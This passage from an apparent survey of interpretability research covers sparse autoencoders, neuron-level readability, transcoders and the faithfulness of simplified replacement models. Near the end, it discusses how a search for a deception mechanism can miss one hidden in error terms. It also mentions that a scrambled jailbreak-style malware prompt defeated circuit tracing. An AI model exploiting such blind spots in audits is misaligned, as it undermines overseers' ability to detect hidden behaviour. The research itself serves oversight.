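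Interventions on the network's activations had the opposite weakness here. The earlier explanation had passed several such tests, but when Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the explanation could not describe, the results also favored the explanation. Passing the tests was therefore weak evidence that the explanation was right.

Better understanding can also reveal structure in what looked like noise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but they had to run it on every input to find out what it did in between. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron has an angle, that the angles are spread almost evenly around a circle, and that the angle governing a neuron's output is twice the one governing its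 input. Adding up the neurons is then like adding up thin rectangles under a curve. For inputs *a* and *b* and a possible answer *c*, the sum approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a+b−c)),

where φ runs once around the circle, k is a frequency that the network has learned, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The result is largest when *c* is the correct sum. Mathematicians have long known how to limit the error of such an approximation from the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve. This gave the researchers a useful limit on the MLP's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. At least some of what looks structureless may therefore just be unexplained.

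### Attempts on language models

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) is an attempt to build such proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a learned dictionary of features, each of which describes activations at several layers at once. The researchers trained crosscoders on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and worked out how far the model's real activations could drift from the crosscoder's reconstruction. If εₗ is the largest possible error at layer l, then

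εₗ ≤ Kₗ εₗ₋₁ + τₗ.

Here τₗ is the new error that arises at layer l, and Kₗ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. If Kₗ were 2 at each of 12 layers, an error at the start could grow 4,096-fold. The researchers got a meaningful bound for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

Part of the new error comes from interactions between features. The proof would be simple if each neuron responded to only one feature at a time, so the researchers treat the strongest feature at each neuron as the explanation and the others as error. In ordinary crosscoders, the strongest feature made up only about 30% of the total. Penalising interactions during training raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error.

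The researchers also deleted all but the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer. A crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance of its full reconstruction, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The language model was the same in both cases, so much of the apparent interaction came from the choice of dictionary. Heavier penalties made the full reconstruction worse.

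*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses solvers, which are programs that check logical claims automatically. Removing the final layer norm made the checks easier, but at the scale of GPT-2, attention was still an obstacle because its scores multiply together two sets of computed numbers, each with 768 entries. The paper therefore also reports tests of small parts of GPT-2 on new prompts, which measure accuracy but don't prove it. In one round, the part that handles quotation marks was right on all 256 prompts, and the part that handles brackets was right on 247.

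In the interview with Filan, Gross said that nothing so far looked like a fundamental barrier to larger proofs, but that noise was among the biggest problems. Further training might suppress noise that serves no purpose, but it can't simply remove noise from parts of the network that are important for other inputs. Filan suggested calculating a random sample of the error terms and inferring from them that the rest are small too. Gross liked the idea and had been looking for someone to try it, together with ordinary proofs for the parts of the network that people understand. The result would hold only with high probability, and the sample could still miss a few large errors.

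## Describing activations by a few learned features

Researchers have extracted programs and proofs only from small networks, most of them trained on a single task. For language models, they more often settle for describing the activations on one piece of text at a time. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

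Many of a model's neurons, the intermediate numbers inside each MLP, seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) therefore argued that neurons are not natural units for people to understand, although reading them directly would be simpler than learning features. The standard explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts to store than neurons, so it gives each concept a direction spread across many neurons. These directions overlap, but the overlaps do little harm because only a few concepts are present at any moment. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions.

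### Encoder, code and dictionary

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a list with one number for every dictionary entry, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its number and adds up the results. In the version that Gao and colleagues used as a baseline,

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + c), x̂ = W_dec z + b.

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, and b and c are learned offsets. Each column is called a feature, and its number in z is its strength. For example, the code at the word "Paris" might be 4.1 for a feature that responds to French cities, 2.0 for one that responds to capitals, 0.7 for one that responds to the start of a list, and zero for every other feature.

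Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ,

the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero, but it also makes the others too small. If a single feature of unit length has a true strength of 10, the minimum of (10 − z)² + λz is at z = 10 − λ/2, so λ = 2 gives 9. Gao and colleagues avoided this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest strengths for each token, a design known as TopK.

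This objective doesn't refer to meaning, so a person or a language model names the features afterwards by looking at the texts that activate them. Some features never activate. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, these could make up as much as 90% of a dictionary, although they reduced the share to 7% in their dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4.

### Counting the bits

Ayonrinde and colleagues treat an SAE as a way to send activations to a friend. The sender runs the encoder and transmits the code, and the receiver runs the decoder. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each strength takes B bits, the code is at most about

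L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits long. The second term, which says which features are active, grows with the dictionary. For the GPT-2 dictionary discussed earlier, with 65 of 25,000 features active at 7 bits each, doubling the dictionary adds one bit to each active feature's address. To break even, the larger dictionary has to manage with 62 active features instead of 65. It also adds another 134 million bits to the decoder.

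Counting only active features would always favour the larger dictionary, however small the reduction, right up to the one that simply stores every activation.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tested their accounting on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs with different widths and sparsity levels but the same reconstruction error, then compared the lengths of their codes. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned dots and small fragments. Very wide dictionaries with few active features learned whole digits that looked like copies of training images. The SAE with the shortest code was between these extremes, and its features were longer strokes that several digits could share.

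The result is pleasing, but the experiment didn't include a language model. The researchers counted the information in the codes but not in the dictionary, so they understated how much a wider dictionary adds to the description length. They also used description length only to choose among trained SAEs, which requires training many of them first.

The same accounting helps decide when a feature should split in two. Suppose concepts A and B each appear in 10% of inputs, independently. A dictionary can have one feature for A and one for B, or three features that never overlap: A alone, B alone, and both together. The three-feature version has fewer active features on average, 0.19 compared with 0.20. But if we encode only whether each feature is on, and encode each one separately, it takes 0.954 bits per input, compared with 0.938 for the two-feature version, so the split isn't worthwhile.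 If A and B instead occur together in 8% of inputs and alone in 2% each, the split is worthwhile, because the three-feature version needs 0.69 bits while the two-feature version still needs 0.938.

Minimising bits can also mean using *more* active features. If half of a set of texts are about animals and a quarter of the set are about birds, an ordinary SAE might learn "bird" and "other animal", which are never active together. Using "animal" and "bird" instead, and encoding "bird" only when "animal" is active, raises the average number of active features per text from 0.5 to 0.75 but cuts the average code length from 1.62 bits to 1.5.

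In addition to brevity, Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each feature separately, so that the explanation of several features is the sum of their individual explanations. A complex nonlinear decoder might produce shorter codes, but a reader couldn't tell what one feature contributes without knowing which others are active.

### Why good compression mixes concepts

An efficient code can still have features that mix unrelated concepts. Mencattini and colleagues study this conflict by assuming that the true concepts are known. Each concept has its own direction, and an activation is the sum of the directions of whichever concepts are present. They then define three quantities:

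- The rate R is the average number of active features.
- The distortion D is the average squared reconstruction error.
- The polysemanticity P is the average, over features, of 1 minus the largest squared cosine between the feature's direction and any true concept.

A feature that points exactly along one concept adds nothing to P. A feature that points halfway between two perpendicular concepts has a squared cosine of ½ with each, so its polysemanticity is ½.

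Their exact results need strong assumptions. Concept directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and a concept is either fully present or absent. The SAE has no offsets, and each feature's direction is a plain sum of one or more concepts. For a dictionary in which each feature stands for a single concept and never fires when that concept is absent,

D + R = the average number of concepts present.

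For each concept that is present, the SAE adds either 1 to the rate by including it or 1 to the distortion by omitting it. Adding a count to a squared error makes sense here only because every concept has length 1. Omitting a concept of length 3 would add 9 to the distortion.

Features that combine concepts can do better than this identity allows. If concepts A and B occur together in 30% of inputs and each occurs alone in another 5%, an input contains 0.7 concepts on average.

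| Dictionary | Rate | Distortion | Polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 |
| A, B | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B together | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A and B together, A alone, B alone | 0.40 | 0 | 0.17 |

With room for one feature, the joint feature has both a lower rate and a lower distortion than a feature for A. By the identity, a dictionary of single-concept features with a distortion of 0.10 would need a rate of 0.60, twice that of the joint feature. With room for three features, mixing concepts still helps, because it cuts the rate from 0.70 to 0.40 with no error. The incentive to mix concepts also remains when we count bits, since the three-feature code takes about 1.45 bits and the two-feature code 1.87.

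Mencattini and colleagues stress that the co-occurrence of concepts is what matters, and that correlation is at best a proxy for it. In the one-feature case, the joint feature has less distortion than a feature for A if A and B occur together more often than A occurs alone. Two independent concepts that are each present in 60% of inputs meet this condition, even though their correlation is zero. If A is present in 9% of inputs and B in 4%, always alongside A, the correlation is 0.65, but a feature for A has less distortion than the joint feature. The distinction is less important for rare concepts, because when each concept is present in less than half of inputs, the condition can hold only if they are positively correlated.

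They also ran an experiment with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where the directions can't all be perpendicular as they had assumed. The conflict appeared there too, with less polysemantic dictionaries having larger errors at a given rate. They conclude that no change to the SAE can remove the conflict, so reducing polysemanticity without increasing rate or distortion requires different training data. That goes further than the evidence, because nobody knows the true concepts in a language model or how often they occur together. The one theorem that holds without the simplifying assumptions shows that a stricter limit on polysemanticity can never improve the best achievable rate or distortion, but not that it must make either worse.

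When researchers don't know the true concepts, they judge features by indirect scores. Mencattini and colleagues checked nine such scores on existing SAEs for Gemma, Google's family of open models. They compared pairs in which one SAE had a rate and distortion at least as low as the other's, and expected that SAE to be more polysemantic. A popular score, based on whether a language model can describe a feature, ranked 89% of TopK pairs in the opposite order, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The score may be misleading, but the test may be too, because the theory concerns the best possible SAE at each rate and distortion, and an ordinary SAE can have higher rate, distortion and polysemanticity than another.

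### Information hidden in the strengths

A list of active features usually leaves out their exact strengths. In the GPT-2 example, the 65 strengths take up 455 of the code's 1,405 bits, and the labels describe none of them.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) describes a feature in a small language model that fired on special characters inside Python documentation strings, but only in the top 70% of its range of activation strengths. Its weaker activations occurred in many kinds of text unrelated to code. The label "code documentation" will therefore mislead a reader when the activation is weak, although the decoder will use the weak value to improve its reconstruction.

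They tried to keep information from being hidden in the feature strengths by forcing every strength to be 0 or 1. Most of their results are for transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input. To measure readability, they had a language model write a description of each feature and then use it to pick out the text on which the feature fired.

The binary features matched or beat ordinary features on average readability, but they had larger reconstruction errors and raised the language model's loss more. The gain in readability disappeared when the researchers weighted each feature by how often it fired. Some binary features fired on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning, while no ordinary feature in the layer they examined fired on more than 10%.

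Weighting features by how often they fire can greatly change their average readability score. Suppose that 99 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9 for readability, while one other feature fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is almost 0.9, but the weighted average is 0.57 because that one feature accounts for 83% of all firings.

Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in weak activations had moved into these frequent features. This is plausible because a binary feature that fires half the time can carry a full bit per token, while one that fires on 0.1% of tokens carries only about 0.01 bits. They also suggest, but say they can't prove, that polysemanticity may be impossible to eliminate. One exception in their results is a single run on a model with 1.7 billion parameters, more than ten times larger than their main one, in which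 the binary features stayed ahead even after weighting, by 0.80 to 0.66 on one test and 0.70 to 0.67 on another.

The readability scores may also be too high. One binary feature got perfect scores with a description about searching, but it didn't fire on several occurrences of "search" and similar words. The test didn't detect this because it compared passages where the feature fired with random passages, which rarely contain those words.

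### The remainder

An SAE never reconstructs activations perfectly, and larger dictionaries may not fix this. Gao and colleagues found that the error falls predictably as the dictionary grows, but their curves fit much better when they assumed the error levels off above zero. They suggested that activations contain something other than sparse features, possibly unstructured noise.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two Gemma models and a Llama model on ordinary text, subtracted each SAE's reconstruction from the real activation, and tried to predict this error from the activation. Some function must be able to do this, because the SAE computes its reconstruction from the activation alone. A linear function worked surprisingly well, typically accounting for about half of the error vector, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72%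 depending on the SAE. Another linear function predicted the error's squared length, usually accounting for at least 70% of its variation and in many cases more than 90%.

Part of the explanation is probably that an SAE misses whole groups of directions. If it ignores a direction, the error along that direction is the activation's value there, which is a linear function of the activation. SAEs' tendency to make everything slightly too small can't be the main cause, because it would make the predicted error point the same way as the activation, with a cosine near 1. The actual cosine was about 0.5.

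However, predicting the error with a linear function doesn't explain it. The function is a matrix with millions of entries, and it takes the original activation as input, so someone who has only the SAE's code can't use it to recover what is missing.

The half of the error that a linear function can't predict may be a bigger problem. With the number of active features held fixed, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of the Gemma models as dictionaries grew by orders of magnitude, and it fell only a little in other layers. Larger and smaller SAEs also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on the two kinds of error, the one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. So nonlinear error probably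 contains fewer features that a larger dictionary would learn than linearly predictable error does. Losing it still harms the language model's predictions, since restoring it improved them roughly in proportion to its size.

Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best combination of features, while keeping the dictionary fixed, cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. SAE outputs from earlier parts of the model could predict up to about 10% of the total error. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small dense channel alongside the sparse features. This would improve the reconstruction but put some of the activation back into a form that people can't read.

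### What larger dictionaries have achieved

The best-known attempt to scale up is Gao and colleagues' 2024 dictionary for GPT-4. They found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced GPT-4's activations, its loss matched that of a model trained with only about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. There doesn't appear to be a newer published figure on this measure for a frontier model, so it isn't clear how much better a current dictionary would do.

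Recent work mostly reports loss recovered, the measure that makes SAEs look better. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs recovered 94% to 98% of the loss, but with roughly 1,100 to 2,000 features active per token, far too many to read. Training one type of SAE on ten times as much randomly chosen data raised its loss recovered from 97.2% to only 97.7%. According to the paper, SAEs that perform equally well may also contain different features. If two SAEs of similar quality describe the same activation differently, at least some of the description comes from the SAE's training and not from the model.

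*Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a test on a transformer whose MLPs are built to output a sum of a few fixed vectors, so a perfect dictionary would list exactly those vectors. The average cosine similarity between the true vectors and their closest matches was 53% higher for a transcoder than for an SAE. So even when activations are sparse sums, learning to reconstruct them doesn't guarantee finding the vectors that were summed.

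Researchers are still developing SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in March 2025 that it was giving them lower priority after disappointing results on practical tasks, but it has since released a suite of SAEs for Gemma 3. Neuronpedia, a site that hosts interpretability tools, lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) introduced a variant that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

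### Whether features survive rounding and pruning

Rounding the strengths adds little error unless the rounding is extreme. In the MNIST experiment, Ayonrinde and colleagues cut each strength to about 5 bits, which changed the total squared error of 0.015 by only about 0.0001. The binary features show that a single bit is usually too few, even when the features are trained to use only one.

Removing the unreadable features from a description is riskier. Quirke and colleagues sorted the features of a binary transcoder by readability, divided them into groups that fired equally often, and removed one group at a time. The removals affected the language model's loss about equally, except that removing either of the two most readable groups had a larger effect. A summary that keeps only features with clear labels will therefore omit much of what the model uses.

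None of these experiments tested whether a dictionary still fits after someone prunes or quantises the language model itself. At four bits per weight, larger models keep nearly all their benchmark performance, so their activations probably stay close enough for most features to keep working. Features for rare facts may be more fragile, given how many memorised facts the biography models lost at that precision. This would be easy to test directly by running the same SAE on the original and compressed models and comparing which features fire.

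### Reading the neurons after all

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that researchers had abandoned neurons because they misread the evidence. A neuron in a current language model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Based on preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Anthropic's researchers couldn't form any hypothesis about the typical neuron in a small one-layer model.

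Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and better architectures. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an old image model, with modern improvements but the same size and data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in its last layer rose from almost none to at least 99%. In Cammarata's experiments, smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for different kinds of car. Superposition predicts instead that a network with too few neurons will represent unrelated concepts with the same neuron.

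The 90% figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't watched the neuron develop might count two unrelated jobs instead of one that had expanded. The figure also depends on how many weak activations the count includes. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the number a rough guide.

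Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLPs, called experts. On each token, they switched off all but the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the chosen experts, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. When a judge model simulated strong activations from these descriptions alone, it recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. They acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

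These results mostly concern strong activations, where SAE features are also easiest to interpret. As with SAEs, the model's loss can rise only slightly even when its abilities get much worse.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, look at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output is the same both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, since a neuron could add only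 one concept at a time and still respond to many unrelated inputs.

They also found that a neuron's output means roughly the same thing in most layers, so descriptions from different layers can be compared. Changing a fact usually required altering many neurons, but most of those neurons represented related concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

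A neuron-based code also shortens the total description because its decoder is already part of the model, so nobody has to train or send a separate dictionary. The code itself may still be long. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features. But inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested 23 open models and found that the number of neurons needed per token grows with model size. With the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss, the smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9% of its neurons, about 14,000, while the largest needed 21.5%, about 286,000. Specifying which neurons are active in the largest model would alone take about a million bits per token.

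The same study found that the model Tigges and colleagues tested looks less sparse when the count includes an always-on expert, which they had left untouched. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although 12% is enough with a better ranking.

Even when a single neuron is easy to describe, a description of all the neurons active on one token can still be far too long to read. Explaining why the model produced a particular word may require only a small fraction of those 286,000 neurons, but researchers have to find out which ones. Neurons also cover only the MLPs, so researchers still need SAEs or some other choice of directions to describe what attention moves between positions or what has accumulated in the residual stream.

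## Simplified models that match the original on familiar inputs and fail on others

Researchers usually test a dictionary of features on the kind of text they trained it on. But people often want to understand a network to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried. To check whether a summary helps with that, researchers can turn it into a simplified model, a working copy of the network that replaces some of its parts with something easier to read. They can then run the copy and the original on unfamiliar inputs and see whether the two still agree.

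### Brackets and computer code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tried this on very small transformers. The first ones had two layers, each with one attention head, and learned to continue strings of correctly nested brackets. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. The test was to predict closing brackets that came at least ten positions after their opening brackets.

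The networks seem to do this in two steps. The first layer computes the nesting depth at each position, and the second layer's head attends to the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. After ( [ ] { }, for example, the depth is 1, and the most recent opening bracket at that depth is the round one, so its closing bracket must be round.

For each position, the head computes two lists of 32 numbers, a key and a query. The attention score for a pair of positions depends on how well one position's query lines up with the other's key. Friedman and colleagues collected keys and queries from 1,000 training strings and simplified them in two ways. The first used singular value decomposition to find the directions that account for most of their size, and kept only the top few. The second grouped them with k-means and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster, much as earlier researchers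 had done with the hidden states of recurrent networks.

Four of 32 directions were enough for the simplified network to agree with the original nearly 100% of the time on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified network differed from it considerably. On strings nested more than 10 deep, the original was right about 75% of the time, and the simplified versions matched it less well. A version with eight directions did poorly on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

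Almost every new string drawn from the training distribution has a pattern that didn't occur in training, and results on such strings were nearly identical to those on the longer strings with new patterns. The familiar strings were also unusually short, with at most 30 symbols. The near-perfect agreement therefore held only for a narrow and fairly easy subset of the inputs that resembled the training data.

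When the simplified network attended to a different bracket than the original network did, the two brackets were usually an even number of positions apart. This suggests that the few remaining directions capture coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but don't clearly distinguish depth 5 from depth 7. For depths beyond 10, the original network may also use directions that barely show up in the training strings, so the decomposition drops them.

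A further simplification put all of the head's attention on the highest-scoring position. It matched the original except on the deepest strings, where it was slightly more accurate, so anyone relying on it would instead have overestimated how well the network generalises.

The researchers repeated the tests with four-layer transformers that predict the next character in Java functions. They simplified one head at a time and measured agreement only on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go, which the networks had never seen. The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. Cutting one particular head from 64 directions to 16 reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the new languages. That head appears to be an induction head,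 the same copying mechanism that Huang and colleagues extracted as a program.

Some new inputs caused little or no trouble. Deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next. In a task that involved turning simple instructions into commands, agreement between the simplified and original models was no worse when a verb appeared in new combinations, and only slightly worse when the instructions were longer.

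Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to more varied data would close some of the gaps. But a direction can matter a great deal while accounting for little of the variance, like component B in the artificial example near the start, and more varied data won't necessarily move it into the top few components.

These are early results from tiny networks, and they cover only one component at a time. Tests on larger models are less controlled. *Line of Sight* (2025) replaced a vision-language model's image activations at one layer with SAE reconstructions. Accuracy on three question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly, and the paper attributes the drop to differences between the benchmarks and the SAE's training data, which was mostly image captions. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) reports that the reconstruction quality of SAEs trained on web text was unstable across datasets.

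### From describing activations to describing computation

SAEs describe the activations at one point in a network, whereas transcoders describe what a layer does to them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to approximate an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time. If x is the MLP's input and y its output, a transcoder computes

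z = ReLU(W_in x + b_in), ŷ = W_out z + b_out,

and training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖² plus a penalty on active features. SAE features typically combine a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so it is hard to trace how one feature affects another through an MLP. A transcoder replaces those neurons, so researchers can calculate the effect of one feature on another directly.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) argues that researchers underestimated how big a change it was to move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE with understandable features and low error is a valid description of what the activations contain, even if its features are awkward for explaining what the network does next. A transcoder must also be mechanistically faithful, which means computing its output the same way the layer does.

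Olah demonstrates the problem with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ).

For −0.7, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.7. Each number in the training data is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right mechanism, with one feature for each positive number and one for each negative number.

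Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again, making up 5% of the training data in one experiment. The transcoder learned an additional feature that fires on p and outputs p:

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b).

Suppose λ = 1 and b = 2. When x = p, p·x is 3, so the feature has a strength of 1 and produces exactly the right output. It replaces three active features with one, which reduces the penalty. If only one of the first three numbers is nonzero, p·x is at most 1 and the feature stays off. The ordinary features for those three numbers also shifted so that they no longer fired on p.

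The original network does not treat p specially, and changing p slightly reveals the difference. If the first number drops to 0.9, the network outputs (0.9, 1, 1, …). The memorised feature has a strength of 0.9, so on its own it outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, …). This mistake hardly affects the average error, because inputs close to p but not equal to it almost never occur in the training data.

Such features form only when an input is repeated and training favours sparsity. Real training text also contains repeated passages, but the language model may itself have memorised some of them, and a feature for a memorised passage would be accurate.

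Olah proposes a fix that uses the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. At p, each of the network's outputs depends only on its own input, but the memorised feature makes all three of the transcoder's outputs depend equally on all three inputs. Penalising the difference between the network's Jacobian and the transcoder's removed the memorised feature, although some of the ordinary features were still slightly wrong. Olah calls the work preliminary and warns that a transcoder could keep the penalty low by using features that have huge weights but are barely active.

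Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared a transcoder's Jacobian with the original MLP's in a model with 4 billion parameters. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of it came from features that closely copy single neurons, and the remaining features on their own reached about 0.05.

Those remaining features also depended heavily on chance. When the researchers trained a transcoder with a million features twice from different random starting points, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other run. The layer has about as many neurons (20,480, counting positive and negative activations separately), and roughly half of the matching features were copies of these neurons.

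The other features can still be useful despite their low match. Olah expects even a good transcoder to match imperfectly, because a neuron that helps represent several concepts adds unrelated effects to the Jacobian. Transcoders also isolated two-word phrases much better than neurons did. For 76% of the phrases tested, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase, compared with almost none for neurons. But Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure that the original model represents the phrases this way.

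### What an error term restores

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all of a language model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. With 10 million features, this "replacement model" predicted the same next token as the original 18-layer model on 50% of prompts. The researchers had left out easy prompts, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher.

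Errors also build up from layer to layer. The transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the replacement model it receives activations that already contain errors from earlier layers. Even on familiar text, then, its inputs differ somewhat from those it was trained on.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model, record what the transcoder gets wrong at each layer and token, and add it back as a constant:

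y = ŷ + e, where e = y − ŷ.

They also copy the original's attention patterns and the amounts by which layer norm divides. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt.

The error term makes up for any mistake by the transcoder, so this match is not evidence that the transcoder is right. A transcoder that output only zeros would match just as well, with e equal to the MLP's entire output. In the researchers' diagrams of a computation, error terms influence later features, but nothing leads into them, so they "pop out of nowhere". Error terms are also fixed, so if someone suppresses a feature, the replacement keeps adding the same constants, even though the original MLPs may respond in ways the transcoder misses.

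For some prompts, the error terms cover nearly everything of interest. In one test, someone used scrambled text, with odd capitals and misplaced letters, to ask a model for malware, and the model refused. Almost everything in the diagram at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what led to the refusal. They note that the prompt was very different from typical text. This is a serious weakness because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write such prompts.

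The diagrams are more reliable on ordinary prompts. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model one at a time and compared the effects on other features with those the diagrams implied. Over 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes to the original and simplified models. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over subsequent layers.

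Copying the attention patterns also leaves out why the model attended where it did. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a diagram shows that the model predicts "Sally" because the name appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to the name because "Aunt" came before it.

### Concluding that a mechanism does not exist

If researchers search a replacement model for a mechanism for deceiving users and find none, the original may still have one. The search would rule it out only if every mechanism in the original had a counterpart in the replacement, and identical outputs don't establish that. The replacement could produce the same outputs in a different way, or the mechanism could be hidden in the error terms or the copied attention patterns. It could also be active only on unusual inputs, where replacements tend to be least accurate.

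Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, give an example in which the inference fails. They built a two-layer network by hand to compute whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer compares each pair, and the second combines the results. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. The combining step, which the network needs to work, therefore doesn't appear in the transcoder.

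The training penalty encourages such shortcuts. Activating a new feature in a later layer adds that feature's full penalty, but letting an already active feature write to more layers adds relatively little. The penalty for writing to N layers is about √N times the penalty for writing to one.

Lange and colleagues found signs of the same problem in Gemma-2-2B. When the model recites the MIT software licence, it correctly predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Transcoders trained separately for each layer attributed part of this prediction to general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its diagram suggested pure memorisation. But suppressing the verb features changed the model's prediction to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. They say they can't be certain which account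 of the memorised licence is correct.

Commenting on an online version of the work, one reader argued that an unfaithful description matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. Lange and colleagues replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on every input and still be different methods. The reader's standard seems right for someone who only wants predictions. But nobody can test every input, and knowing the actual steps is one of the few ways to predict what a network will do on the untested ones.

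### Proposed remedies

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, calls this the proxy fidelity problem. One remedy it proposes is interchange intervention, in which researchers replace an intermediate value in the original model with the value it takes on another input, do the same in the simplified model, and compare the outputs. Suppose that in the network built by Lange and colleagues, a and b differ but c and d are the same, so the answer is no. If researchers paste in the second comparison from an input where c and d differ, the network's answer changes to yes. The transcoder's answer should stay no, because it has no working feature that reads the comparison. Researchers can also train simplified models to pass such tests, but the tests still cover only the inputs and values that researchers tried.

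The survey also suggests looking for a mathematical bound on how far the two models' computations can differ for a given reconstruction accuracy. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) proposes a framework for certifying when a model that runs on SAE reconstructions can stand in for the original. Low error on a set of inputs can't provide such a bound by itself, since Olah's memorised feature is exact at p but wrong right beside it. A proof would also have to limit how quickly each model's output can change between those inputs.

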